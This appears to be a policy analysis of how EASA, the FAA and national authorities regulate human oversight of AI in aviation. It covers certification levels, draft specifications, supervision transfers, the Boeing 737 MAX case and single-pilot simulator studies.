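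| (c) Interpret the output | Operational explainability and interface | The display distinguishes an obstacle from a lost position |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Human-AI teaming and error management | Pressing the brakes overrides the system |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Failure management and recovery | The aircraft stops clear of the runway and the pilot can continue by hand |

EASA goes beyond Article 14 of the AI Act in two respects. Article 14 is mainly about what a person can learn from a system, while EASA's concept of shared awareness also requires the system to be able to take in what the person knows. EASA also includes training, which the AI Act leaves mostly to the deployer under Article 26. The Commission need not take Article 26 into account in aviation rules.

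EASA originally listed over-reliance among its ethics objectives, but slides it presented in November 2025 show the agency moving it to human factors. It fits better there, since an engineer can test whether a display leads pilots to accept bad advice. The problem is large enough to justify such tests. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure may not carry over to a cockpit.

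Some ethics objectives remain for Level 2. Other EASA slides include an objective that a system must carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. This is relevant to a cockpit because a virtual co-pilot that talks to the same person for hundreds of hours could affect how readily that person contradicts it.

Proving that a design meets these objectives is harder than writing them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible methods, from checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist is enough to confirm that the taxiing system has an override, but only a trial with pilots can show whether they use it in time. Among other questions, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and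 abnormal operations, which a checklist could not answer.

Even an attentive person sees only part of how a system performs. If an arrivals tool misjudged one aircraft type a few times a week across several control positions, no single controller would notice the pattern. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues give the task of finding such patterns to experienced controllers, who continually test the AI, compare errors across sectors and decide in which situations to use it. Safety engineers then trace the causes and turn the controllers' complaints into technical specifications.

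### The first draft specifications

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first draft specifications for AI. EASA presents them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act, which includes Article 14. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA gave the public three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

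The provisions include DS.AI.010 on scope, DS.AI.040 on compliance, DS.AI.130 on risk assessment and DS.AI.170 on human-centred design, according to 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a blog post for the drone industry. Judging by its subject, DS.AI.170 is the closest counterpart to Article 14. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says that explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limits and "can safely intervene when necessary".

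EASA also intends, at first, to limit how critical the functions of approved systems may be and to prohibit safety-related systems from learning in service. A company could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Prohibiting learning in service helps pilots as well as certifiers, because a pilot who learned in January that a system works poorly in snow can rely on that knowledge in March unless the company has announced a new version.

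The specifications form one part of a larger project, rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks:

1. a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation;
2. guidance and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods that EASA recognises in advance as meeting a rule;
3. changes to the rules for the fields named in Article 108 of the AI Act;
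4. changes for other fields, such as aerodromes.

The list of rules to be amended has 17 entries, including the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences. EASA could use these regulations to make competence in overseeing AI a condition of holding a licence. Those changes depend on a second Notice of Proposed Amendment, planned by EASA for 2026, which is to connect the general framework to the existing regulations. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list this proposal on 31 May 2026. In September, EASA's account of its recent AI work still mentioned only the first notice.

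### Landing guidance from camera to cockpit

Issue 2 includes a use case on a visual landing guidance system from a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean. In the simplified version here, a camera films the view ahead, a neural network locates the runway, and a display shows the pilot whether the aircraft is on the right path. The operating limits and classifications are invented to show how the procedure works.

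The applicant first describes the system and the person's role. A display that only improves what the pilot perceives would be Level 1A. If it also recommended breaking off a landing, it would be Level 1B. If it steered the aircraft, it would be at least Level 2A.

The applicant then defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system should work. It might limit these to daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and paved runways. The neural network has its own, more detailed operational design domain, which might specify how bright the image must be and how many pixels wide the runway must appear. These limits partly replace the traceability of ordinary software. Nobody can trace the network's output to a written rule, but the applicant can show that the network produced it under conditions covered by testing.

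Engineers can define such limits in very different levels of detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method for defining both kinds of domain and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The paper reports that the result was more detailed than other published domains for the same use case. A vague domain harms human oversight because a pilot cannot tell when an aircraft has left limits that nobody stated clearly.

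The safety assessment then determines the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. In clear weather, a pilot can see the runway and would probably notice a wrong indication, so the system might be DAL C or D. In fog, the pilot might have nothing else to rely on, and an error could destroy the aircraft, so the system would be DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing AI components at those levels, so the first version EASA could approve would be for clear weather, when pilots need the system least.

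The lower level depends on the assumption that the pilot will notice errors. If hundreds of accurate landings teach pilots to trust the display over the view through the window, an error becomes more dangerous than assessed, even though the software hasn't changed. The applicant therefore needs evidence for human oversight, just as it does for the camera.

The next stage is learning assurance, EASA's term for systematic work to find and correct errors in how a model learns. Ordinary software tests are of little use for this. Testers normally check that their tests have run every part of a program, but one image activates every neuron in a network to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing. EASA instead expects suitable and correctly labelled data, separate data for training and testing, and measurable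 limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. The applicant must also show that the model behaves as it did in training after engineers transfer it to the aircraft's less powerful computer.

For the human-factors objectives, the applicant could put pilots in a simulator, show them a runway slightly to the left of its true position, and measure how many notice and how soon. The display should disappear or change visibly when conditions leave the domain. Once the system is in service, the company monitors it for errors and gradual changes in the images it receives. EASA would approve the design, while national authorities have a larger part in checking airlines and their crews.

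EASA was likely to approve simpler products first. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected systems that warn of a runway overrun to come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that companies use on the ground. Under its 2026 paper, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, a company might use software to check X-ray images of aircraft parts for cracks. If an inspector examines every image anyway, the software needs little scrutiny of its own. If the inspector examines only the images the software flags, nobody checks the rest, and the company would have to qualify the tool.

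### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 3 on 3 June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where the end user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

According to mefby's summary of the opening chapters, EASA designed two new forms of oversight for these two situations, both intended to satisfy Article 14. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA's announcement of the paper confirms the two situations but does not use the terms "remote oversight" or "delegated oversight".

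Remote oversight can plausibly meet Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override a system, but not that the human be present. A pilot on the ground meets that requirement if the alert arrives early enough, the radio link works, and the pilot can grasp the situation before time runs out. The last condition is the handover problem that Bainbridge identified in 1983. Distance makes it worse because someone at a desk cannot feel the aircraft shake.

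Its weak point is a failure that triggers no alert. If a cargo aircraft wrongly calculates that it has plenty of fuel, the system will not alert anyone. Under Article 14, the overseer should be able to detect anomalies, but a person who looks only when alerted would miss this one. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez describes Level 3A more broadly, as decisions that people can override. A right to override at any time is more useful if the person also has a reason to look. For example, the aircraft could regularly report its fuel to the ground station, where separate software would compare it with the flight plan.

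Delegated oversight is harder to defend as human oversight. Suppose a delivery drone carries a second computer that forces it to land if it leaves an approved corridor. The second computer can react within a fraction of a second and may protect people on the ground better than a tired operator would. But Article 14 requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system, and the second computer is not a natural person. Mitchell describes Level 3B decisions as ones that people cannot override, so they would also fail the test in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

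EASA could reply that people designed the second computer and chose its limits, and that Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into a product. But under the article, those measures are meant to help a person oversee the system. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" let EASA reduce what that person must be able to do, but it is hard to see how they could let EASA drop the requirement for a person altogether. The arrangement would qualify more easily if someone at an operations centre could use the second computer to order the drone to land, although it would then be closer to remote oversight.

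The Commission may still be able to allow delegated oversight, because it only has to take Article 14 into account when it writes aviation rules. It would do better to call the second computer a technical safeguard. Regulators would then ask how reliable and independent it is, including whether it shares sensors or training data with the system it monitors. If both computers depend on the same satellite signal, a false signal could lead the drone out of its corridor without either computer detecting the error.

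In August 2025, before the paper appeared, EASA held a panel on Level 3 oversight with participants from Boeing, Airbus, Rolls-Royce, the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology (EASA, 2025).

The proposed Issue 3 would also give credit for safety benefits. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, mefby reports. This would never apply where a failure could be catastrophic, and an EASA board would decide each case. There is a sound argument for the change, since refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes also leads to deaths. But the benefit may depend on how pilots use the system, so an applicant that overestimates how attentive they are could also overestimate the benefit.

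### Pilots, industry and the ethics survey

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to part of the scale. It told Halldale that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would exclude Level 2, where a system decides and acts while a person watches. In the same article, EASA says it classifies AI systems by their level of authority, so it accepts that some will have authority.

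EASA and the ECA also disagree about what it takes to trust a system. The ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or follow their inputs, processing and decisions. According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. For the landing display, EASA could accept good data, tested limits and a clear warning when the system is outside those limits. The ECA's position seems to require an explanation of how the network found the runway, which current methods can only partly provide.

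The ECA makes a stronger point when it warns that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop answering, or make up an answer without notifying the user. In either case, the pilot needs the alert that EASA's objectives call for, and the designer should not rely on the model alone to detect that it has reached the limits of that domain.

Data could become another source of conflict, because a company monitoring an AI system in service has to record what the system did and how the pilot responded. The ECA wants to prevent punitive or commercial use of this data and to require pilots' collective consent. Pilots who expect their employer to punish them for rejecting a recommendation may accept advice they distrust.

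The training company CAE describes the proposal more favourably, as a set of requirements that are independent of any technology and meant to ensure that AI systems meet safety expectations by design. Mitchell advises flight schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now, because he expects approval of the higher levels to take many years.

EASA also surveyed aviation professionals on eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*, and about two-thirds of respondents had reservations. Respondents were concerned about privacy, accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance, and a majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities. The average may combine strong support for one use with rejection of another, so it is a poor guide to acceptance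 of any particular system.

Some respondents also feared that people would lose their skills, the same problem that could make a dispatcher's stop button unsafe to use. Airlines could respond by having people practice regularly without the system, much as they already use simulators to rehearse rare failures.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

Unlike EASA, which began with general guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual products. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Under the roadmap, the FAA keeps existing certification methods wherever they work and looks for new ones where a project shows a gap. It settles such gaps in an issue paper, which records the evidence the agency will accept from an applicant.

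Collins Aerospace took a small neural network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Collins chose a minor function, at DAL D, in which the pilot makes every decision. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and method, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how the company could show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the network had to meet the usual level of assurance even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

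On EASA's scale, the function would probably be Level 1B. None of the seven principles in the FAA's roadmap classifies systems by the human's role, and one warns against treating AI as a person. Under that principle, responsibility stays with designers and developers, who must show that people can understand or oversee the system's decisions. This fits awkwardly with EASA's language of teaming and collaboration. The difference could affect design, because a company that thinks of its product as a colleague may give it a voice and a name, which could encourage the attachment that EASA's own ethics objectives are meant to prevent.

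EASA and the FAA both want to start with less critical functions and, at least for the first approvals, rule out systems that keep learning in service. They disagree more about evidence. EASA puts considerable weight on how a company developed a model, while the FAA wants proof about the finished product. The FAA has identified six characteristics for applicants to address: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and completeness of the data. All six describe the model, so evidence that a pilot will notice its mistakes has to come from elsewhere in the certification process.

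Manufacturers want one certification process that both EASA and the FAA accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that duplicate certification could make useful AI too expensive to introduce. They place much of their hope in ED-324 / ARP6983, a joint standard that a European and American working group is writing with both authorities taking part. The first version would cover only DAL C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for more critical functions. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and the FAA objected to the standard's emphasis on development processes.

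Publication of the standard has already slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year, according to workshop slides in *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The standard covers the development of machine-learning components, so even if both authorities adopt it, they would probably still have to decide separately what a pilot must know, notice and be able to do.

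## Who supervises AI in European aviation

EASA certifies aircraft designs and drafts Europe's technical rules on AI in aviation, while national authorities license pilots and controllers and supervise most airlines. The Basic Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), establishes this division of work, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Several authorities can therefore supervise the same cockpit AI system, each at a different stage of its life cycle.

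### Rules, certificates and inspections

EASA prepares the binding rules, and the Commission adopts them as delegated and implementing acts. The Commission may not change the content of technical rules without first coordinating with EASA. On its own authority, EASA issues certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance, which contain much of the engineering detail.

EASA certifies the design of aircraft, engines and parts, approves the companies that design them, and orders corrections when a certified design proves unsafe. It is also responsible for many organisations based outside the EU, including foreign airlines that fly there.

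Article 62 gives EASA and the national authorities the same powers within their own areas. They assess applications, issue certificates and carry out inspections, and they can suspend a certificate, ground an aircraft or impose penalties. In the regulation, "oversight" means continuous verification by or on behalf of an authority, which is supervision rather than human oversight of AI.

Any task that the regulation does not assign to EASA generally belongs to the national authority of the state where the company has its principal place of business or, for an airport, the state where the airport is located. Certificates are valid throughout the EU without further checks, so if one authority misjudged an airline's training for an AI system, passengers in all the other states would be exposed to the mistake.

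EASA cannot fine companies directly. It can ask the European Commission to fine a holder of an EASA certificate up to 4% of annual turnover, but only where other measures are inadequate or disproportionate. Losing its certificate would usually be worse for an airline than such a fine.

### Transferring supervision

Under Article 64, a Member State can ask EASA or another Member State to take over some or all of its certification, supervision and enforcement tasks. EASA or the other state may accept only if it considers that it has the resources. It then becomes responsible for those tasks, although the first state can later reclaim them. A small country could, for example, continue to supervise its airports but ask EASA to supervise its air traffic control provider.

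Article 65 lets a company request the transfer if a substantial part of its staff and facilities is, or will be, in other Member States. Related companies based in different states can apply together. EASA and the national authorities concerned have up to 180 days to block the request, and must explain how the transfer would harm their own work.

Wizz Air, a Hungarian low-cost airline, requested such a transfer. According to FlightGlobal, EASA took over supervising the airline's safety, while Hungary kept control of the airline's operating licence and route permits. In February 2026, EASA (2026) listed four airlines whose operator certificates it had issued itself: Wizz Air Hungary, Wizz Air Malta, Eurowings and Eurowings Europe.

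Transferring oversight to EASA could help authorities notice problems with AI. Wizz Air has two airlines, based in Hungary and Malta, and Eurowings has two, based in Germany and Malta. If the same cockpit system misled a few crews at both airlines in a group, each national authority might see only a few reports that seem unrelated, but EASA would receive them all.

### How EASA inspects national authorities

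EASA checks the national authorities through standardisation inspections. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 628/2013*, adopted under the previous Basic Regulation, sets out how these inspections work. EASA decides where and how often to inspect by assessing each authority, using data such as the size of the country's aviation industry, its accidents and earlier inspection results. Authorities get at least ten weeks' notice of a regular inspection and two weeks' notice of an ad hoc one. Inspectors interview staff and examine files, and they may visit airlines to see how well the authority supervises them.

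EASA assigns each breach to one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning | What the national authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| C | The authority applies the rules differently from others, with little direct effect on safety | Propose corrective action within 10 weeks |
| D | The breach could endanger safety if the authority does not correct it in time | Propose a correction and a way to prevent recurrence within 4 weeks |
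| G | The breach is an immediate safety concern | Correct it at once and provide evidence |

For example, inspectors might find that an authority had not asked how an airline's pilots would train for an AI landing aid before letting the airline introduce it. They would probably put this in class D, or in class G if crews were already making dangerous errors.

If the authority fails to act, EASA asks for an explanation and can then report to the Commission. The Commission can order another inspection or start infringement proceedings against the state, which may end in the Court of Justice. It can also require the state to act against a particular airline or other company. Once such a decision takes effect, other Member States no longer have to recognise that company's certificate.

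Article 66 applies when a national authority has serious and lasting problems that endanger safety. At the Commission's request, EASA and the state set up a temporary assistance programme, during which the state remains responsible. If the state recognises that the programme cannot work as planned, it must transfer the affected tasks or solve the problem another way. Article 66 does not allow EASA to take over without the state's agreement.

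### Article 108 and the 2026 correction

*Article 108* of the EU AI Act (2024) amended six articles of the Basic Regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. Those six articles did not cover crew training, airline operations, airports or controllers' licences. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union added seven more articles and called this a "technical correction".

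| Articles of the Basic Regulation | Field | Amended by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 19 | Aircraft design, production and maintenance | AI Act |
| 27 | Training, testing and medical assessment of pilots and cabin crew | 2026 amendment |
| 31 and 32 | Airline operations, and limits on crews' flying and duty hours | 2026 amendment |
| 36 and 39 | Airports, their safety equipment and their operators | 2026 amendment |
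| 43 and 47 | Air traffic control providers and their equipment | AI Act |
| 50 and 53 | Controllers' licences, working hours, training and testing | 2026 amendment |
| 57 and 58 | Drones | AI Act |

The correction matters for human oversight because a clear warning and an easy override do little to help a pilot who has not practised landing without the aid. Article 27 covers the schools and examiners who prepare pilots. Article 31 covers airline procedures, including the list of equipment an aircraft may fly without. If that list allowed flights with a broken AI aid, the Commission could require crews to practise flying without it.

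Articles 32 and 50 concern working hours, and fatigue is one cause of automation bias. However, the new duty applies only to rules about AI safety components, so it does not affect ordinary rest rules. The duty could cover software that predicts fatigue and adjusts rosters to prevent it.

Neither list includes Article 23, on the licences of pilots and cabin crew, or Article 44, on the use of airspace. The omission of Article 23 is odd because Article 50 covers controllers' licences. The stated aim of the correction was to cover the high-risk requirements fully, so this may be a drafting oversight.

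The practical effect is probably small. The Commission can change pilot licences anyway, and EASA already plans to amend the aircrew rules. Part of a pilot's training also depends on the aircraft's design approval. Article 19 covers the data EASA approves with the aircraft, including the minimum syllabus for pilots who want to fly that type. A new cockpit AI system could therefore lead to new compulsory training without any change to Article 23.

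The duty does not expressly bind EASA when it writes certification specifications. EASA based its first draft AI specifications on the same requirements, but a later version could depart from them without breaching the new paragraphs.

### What remains for national AI authorities

Recital 44 of the 2026 amendment leaves aviation's existing authorities in charge, so a national AI authority does not separately decide whether an AI landing aid is safe enough to certify.

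The AI authority does supervise some other AI that airlines use, including customer chatbots and software for recruiting or evaluating staff. Such software can still affect safety. For example, an airline might use AI to rank pilots for promotion, and the system might favour those who rarely override automation. The AI authority would supervise the ranking system, while the aviation authority would have to deal with pilots who had become reluctant to intervene. Each would need information from the other to understand the whole problem.

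An AI tool that proposes instructions to air traffic controllers is not high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III omits air traffic and the aviation entry in Annex I covers only drones. The human oversight requirements in Article 14 can therefore become binding for such a tool only through Commission rules under the Basic Regulation.

### Three products from design to daily use

The table shows how responsibility is usually divided for three products: a cockpit aid that warns pilots when a landing is likely to go wrong, a tool that proposes headings and altitudes to air traffic controllers, and a drone that delivers parcels over a town.

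| Stage | AI landing aid | AI tool for controllers | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | EASA certifies it with the aircraft or as a later change | EASA certifies it if it helps controllers keep aircraft apart | EASA checks riskier designs |
| Company using it | National authority certifies the airline, or EASA after a transfer | National authority certifies the provider, or EASA if its services are pan-European | National authority authorises the flights |
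| People | EASA approves the minimum type training; national authority licenses pilots | National authority licenses controllers | National authority checks that remote pilots are qualified |
| Daily use | The authority that certified the airline inspects it; other states can inspect its aircraft when they land | The authority that certified the provider inspects it | National authority inspects the operator |
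| Design fault | EASA orders a correction | EASA orders a correction to certified equipment | EASA acts on designs it certified; national authority can restrict flights |

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a prototype of such a landing aid, a model trained on Airbus A320 flight data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus. It uses data from between ten and four miles before the runway to predict whether the approach will become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. If so, it sends the pilots a text warning. Staff from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) tried it in a simulator in Munich and found it promising but far from ready for certification.

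Pilots in the project's focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to respond. The aid might catch the rare case they miss, but it could also make them less watchful. This effect may not show up in simulator tests before approval, but after two years of daily use the airline and its supervisor may notice that pilots have stopped checking for themselves. They need to tell EASA, because fixing the problem may require a design change.

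Under a 2023 Commission regulation, the controllers' tool needs an EASA certificate because it supports the separation of aircraft. The provider must then show that it can introduce the tool safely into its own control rooms, and the national authority can review that evidence. SafeTeam studied a more limited assistant that forecasts how complex the traffic will be. National authorities had no dedicated certification route for such advisory tools, so the provider would validate the assistant under its own safety management system.

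The SafeTeam Consortium reports that certification becomes more of a priority for national authorities once a tool moves from advising to taking a leading role in safety-critical work. In the same review, it warns that busy controllers may rely too much on advisory tools. A tool described as advisory in its manual can therefore end up making most of the decisions if a controller accepts nearly every suggestion.

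The review also found that the assistant could not detect whether its forecasts were gradually getting worse and did not show how uncertain they were. If bad advice contributed to an accident, the controller would currently be liable, even though they would have had little chance to detect the error. The responsibilities of the developer and the provider remain unclear. The UK CAA suggests continuously monitoring indicators such as how often controllers intervene and how long they take to detect and resolve conflicts.

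Supervision of a drone starts with its planned flight. The national authority asks where the drone will fly, whom it could hit and what would happen if it lost contact. The answers determine how much proof of a safe design the operator needs. Under the Basic Regulation, the Commission can require a certificate, accept a declaration or exempt low-risk drones from aviation's certification system. Small drones sold to the public are treated much like other consumer products, and market surveillance authorities check them after sale.

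### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the design, and EASA had accepted the American certificate. The authorities had failed to discover what MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, could do. MCAS was conventional software, but the failure is relevant to AI because AI is usually harder to examine.

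US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, these employees handled most of the certification work on the MAX, including work on MCAS. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned and extended its use to low speeds. A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about these changes.

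In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including EASA, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Delegation had left the FAA dependent on Boeing for the information it needed to decide what to check.

In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Most pilots learned of MCAS only after the first crash. They could stop it by switching off the electric trim, which moves the tail, but first they had to recognise the problem amid several misleading alarms. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives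 later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012.

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was still working on new software when the second aircraft crashed.

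EASA suspended the MAX in Europe on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded it. It then set four conditions for the aircraft's return:

- EASA itself would approve Boeing's changes, without delegating this to the FAA.
- EASA would carry out a broader review of the design.
- Investigators had to understand the accidents sufficiently.
- Crews had to receive adequate training.

EASA conducted its own test flights and cleared the modified Boeing 737 MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Both authorities required simulator training. Unlike the FAA, EASA also allowed crews to silence a false stall warning that shakes the control column, because it could distract them while they were trying to regain control.

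The EU and the United States still recognise each other's certificates under an agreement that took effect in 2011. Article 68 of the EU's Basic Regulation permits such recognition and authorises EASA to assess foreign authorities. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, EASA announced that it would itself examine safety-critical features of American designs more closely. In December 2020 the US Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems such as MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and gave the agency more control over company employees who act on its behalf.

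The FAA and EASA have since turned to making approvals faster. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that their leaders will regularly review certification, flight deck automation and data sharing. The reviews could improve safety if the agencies tell each other about problems sooner. But it would be a step backwards if EASA again had to accept an important automated function without examining how pilots respond when it fails.

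Under European law, authorities can also delegate certification and inspection tasks to accredited outside bodies, and approved design companies can receive the right to issue some certificates themselves. AI will create strong pressure to use these options, because the people who know a model best often work for the company that made it.

### Whether authorities have the expertise

The Basic Regulation requires national authorities to have the necessary resources and qualified staff, but there is little public evidence on how many of those staff can judge AI. The available figures are for inspection in general. EASA's *Standardisation* page, last updated in March 2023, reports about 100 inspections of national authorities in a typical year, involving around 40 EASA staff and 100 experts from those authorities. The inspections cover everything from maintenance to airports, and the page does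 not list how many of these staff and experts know about machine learning.

EASA's inspections may not reveal that an aviation authority lacks AI expertise. The 2013 rules require inspectors to know aviation law, auditing and their own technical field, but do not separately require knowledge of software or AI. The data used to assess authorities, such as accidents and past breaches, mostly reflect problems that have already appeared, so an authority could have an excellent record with conventional aircraft but no one able to question a manufacturer's training data.

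Evidence from the SafeTeam research project is more encouraging. The UK and Spanish authorities examined its three AI tools, and three EASA representatives attended the opening workshop in 2023. The reviewers identified serious weaknesses, including the missing check for declining forecasts. However, a research project with two national authorities, one of them from outside the EU, is little evidence of whether smaller authorities have the capacity to handle regular applications.

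Demand for this expertise will spread beyond aircraft certification. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a move towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. Inspectors who specialise in crew training or airports would then need to understand AI as well.

Article 63 provides for a European pool of inspectors from which any national authority can request help, so not every authority has to hire its own specialists. The pool is voluntary and depends on who is available, so it will be of limited use if every authority needs the same few experts at once. An authority that borrows an inspector pays the costs but can recover them through fees charged to the company under inspection.

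## The EASA study of flying with one pilot at the controls

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to have one pilot fly during cruise while the other slept, with both at the controls for take-off and landing, according to Travel Tomorrow. The industry calls this extended minimum crew operations (eMCO). Single-pilot operations, in which one person flies the whole way, might follow later.

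EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the work, with partners including the consultancy Deep Blue and the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

### What the manufacturers proposed

Very long flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns to rest. Under eMCO, two pilots could manage some of these flights without them. In the version the researchers tested, one pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes, with the autopilot on and no bad weather expected. If anything demanding happened, the pilot flying would wake the other. New systems would detect a pilot who had fallen ill, keep the aircraft stable and reduce the workload.

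Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) write in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that they could not estimate how well these systems would work because the manufacturers gave no details of them.

European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then take 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposed periods of flying alone are about three times as long, and airlines would plan them in advance.

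Airbus argued that pilots could "better organise their presence in the cockpit". The pilots' association ECA thinks the purpose is instead to stretch the legal limits on flying hours by giving pilots longer rests on board. Assuming those limits would stay the same, Rutten and colleagues expected costs for equipment and training but no clear savings. The commercial case therefore seems to depend on changing the limits. Changing them would also affect safety, because a pilot who woke a colleague early might cut short the rest the crew needed to reach the destination legally.

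### Two simulator experiments

| | Airbus A350 trials | Airbus A320 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Munich | Braunschweig |
| Crews | 9 | 5 |
| Pilot flying alone | Co-pilot | Captain |
| Resting pilot | Captain, awake outside the simulator | Co-pilot, asleep in the cockpit seat |
| Events | A sick passenger; the loss of two hydraulic systems | An airport closure and an engine fire |
| Main measures | Self-rated workload and awareness, video, choice of airport | Sleep recordings, self-rated fatigue and boredom, response times |

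Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe the A350 trials of September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger ten minutes after the captain had left. The passenger lost consciousness, seemed to recover, and then became so ill that a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile, Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport, closed because of strong crosswinds.

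Four co-pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and five waited for the last. Their workload was modest, with a median mental demand of 3 out of 10. Finding a suitable airport caused more trouble. One co-pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised his mistake only when he explained the decision to the captain. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon because he had missed the closure notice.

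The second flight was from Munich to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic, and the co-pilot's checklist required an immediate call to the captain. As the captain sat down, another hydraulic system lost fluid. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain could only observe and be briefed, to allow for the grogginess that follows sleep.

The co-pilots' median rating of mental demand rose to 7.9, and two gave the maximum of 10. All nine switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed because a second alarm sounded. Three crews calculated their landing distance without the engines' reverse thrust, which left London as the only airport with a long enough runway. The flight there took about an hour longer, although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether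 these crews had forgotten reverse thrust or wanted a safety margin.

In 8 of the 18 runs, the co-pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain. The crew later changed the airport in 4 of those 8, so a second look changed an important decision often enough to matter. A change does not prove that the first choice was wrong, since competent pilots can prefer different airports. The trials had no comparison group in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout.

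Captains did not fully keep to the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, and several pilots called it artificial. These captains had been awake in a briefing room or coffee bar. A captain who had really been asleep might be much less fit to help but just as eager, because people judge their own grogginess poorly.

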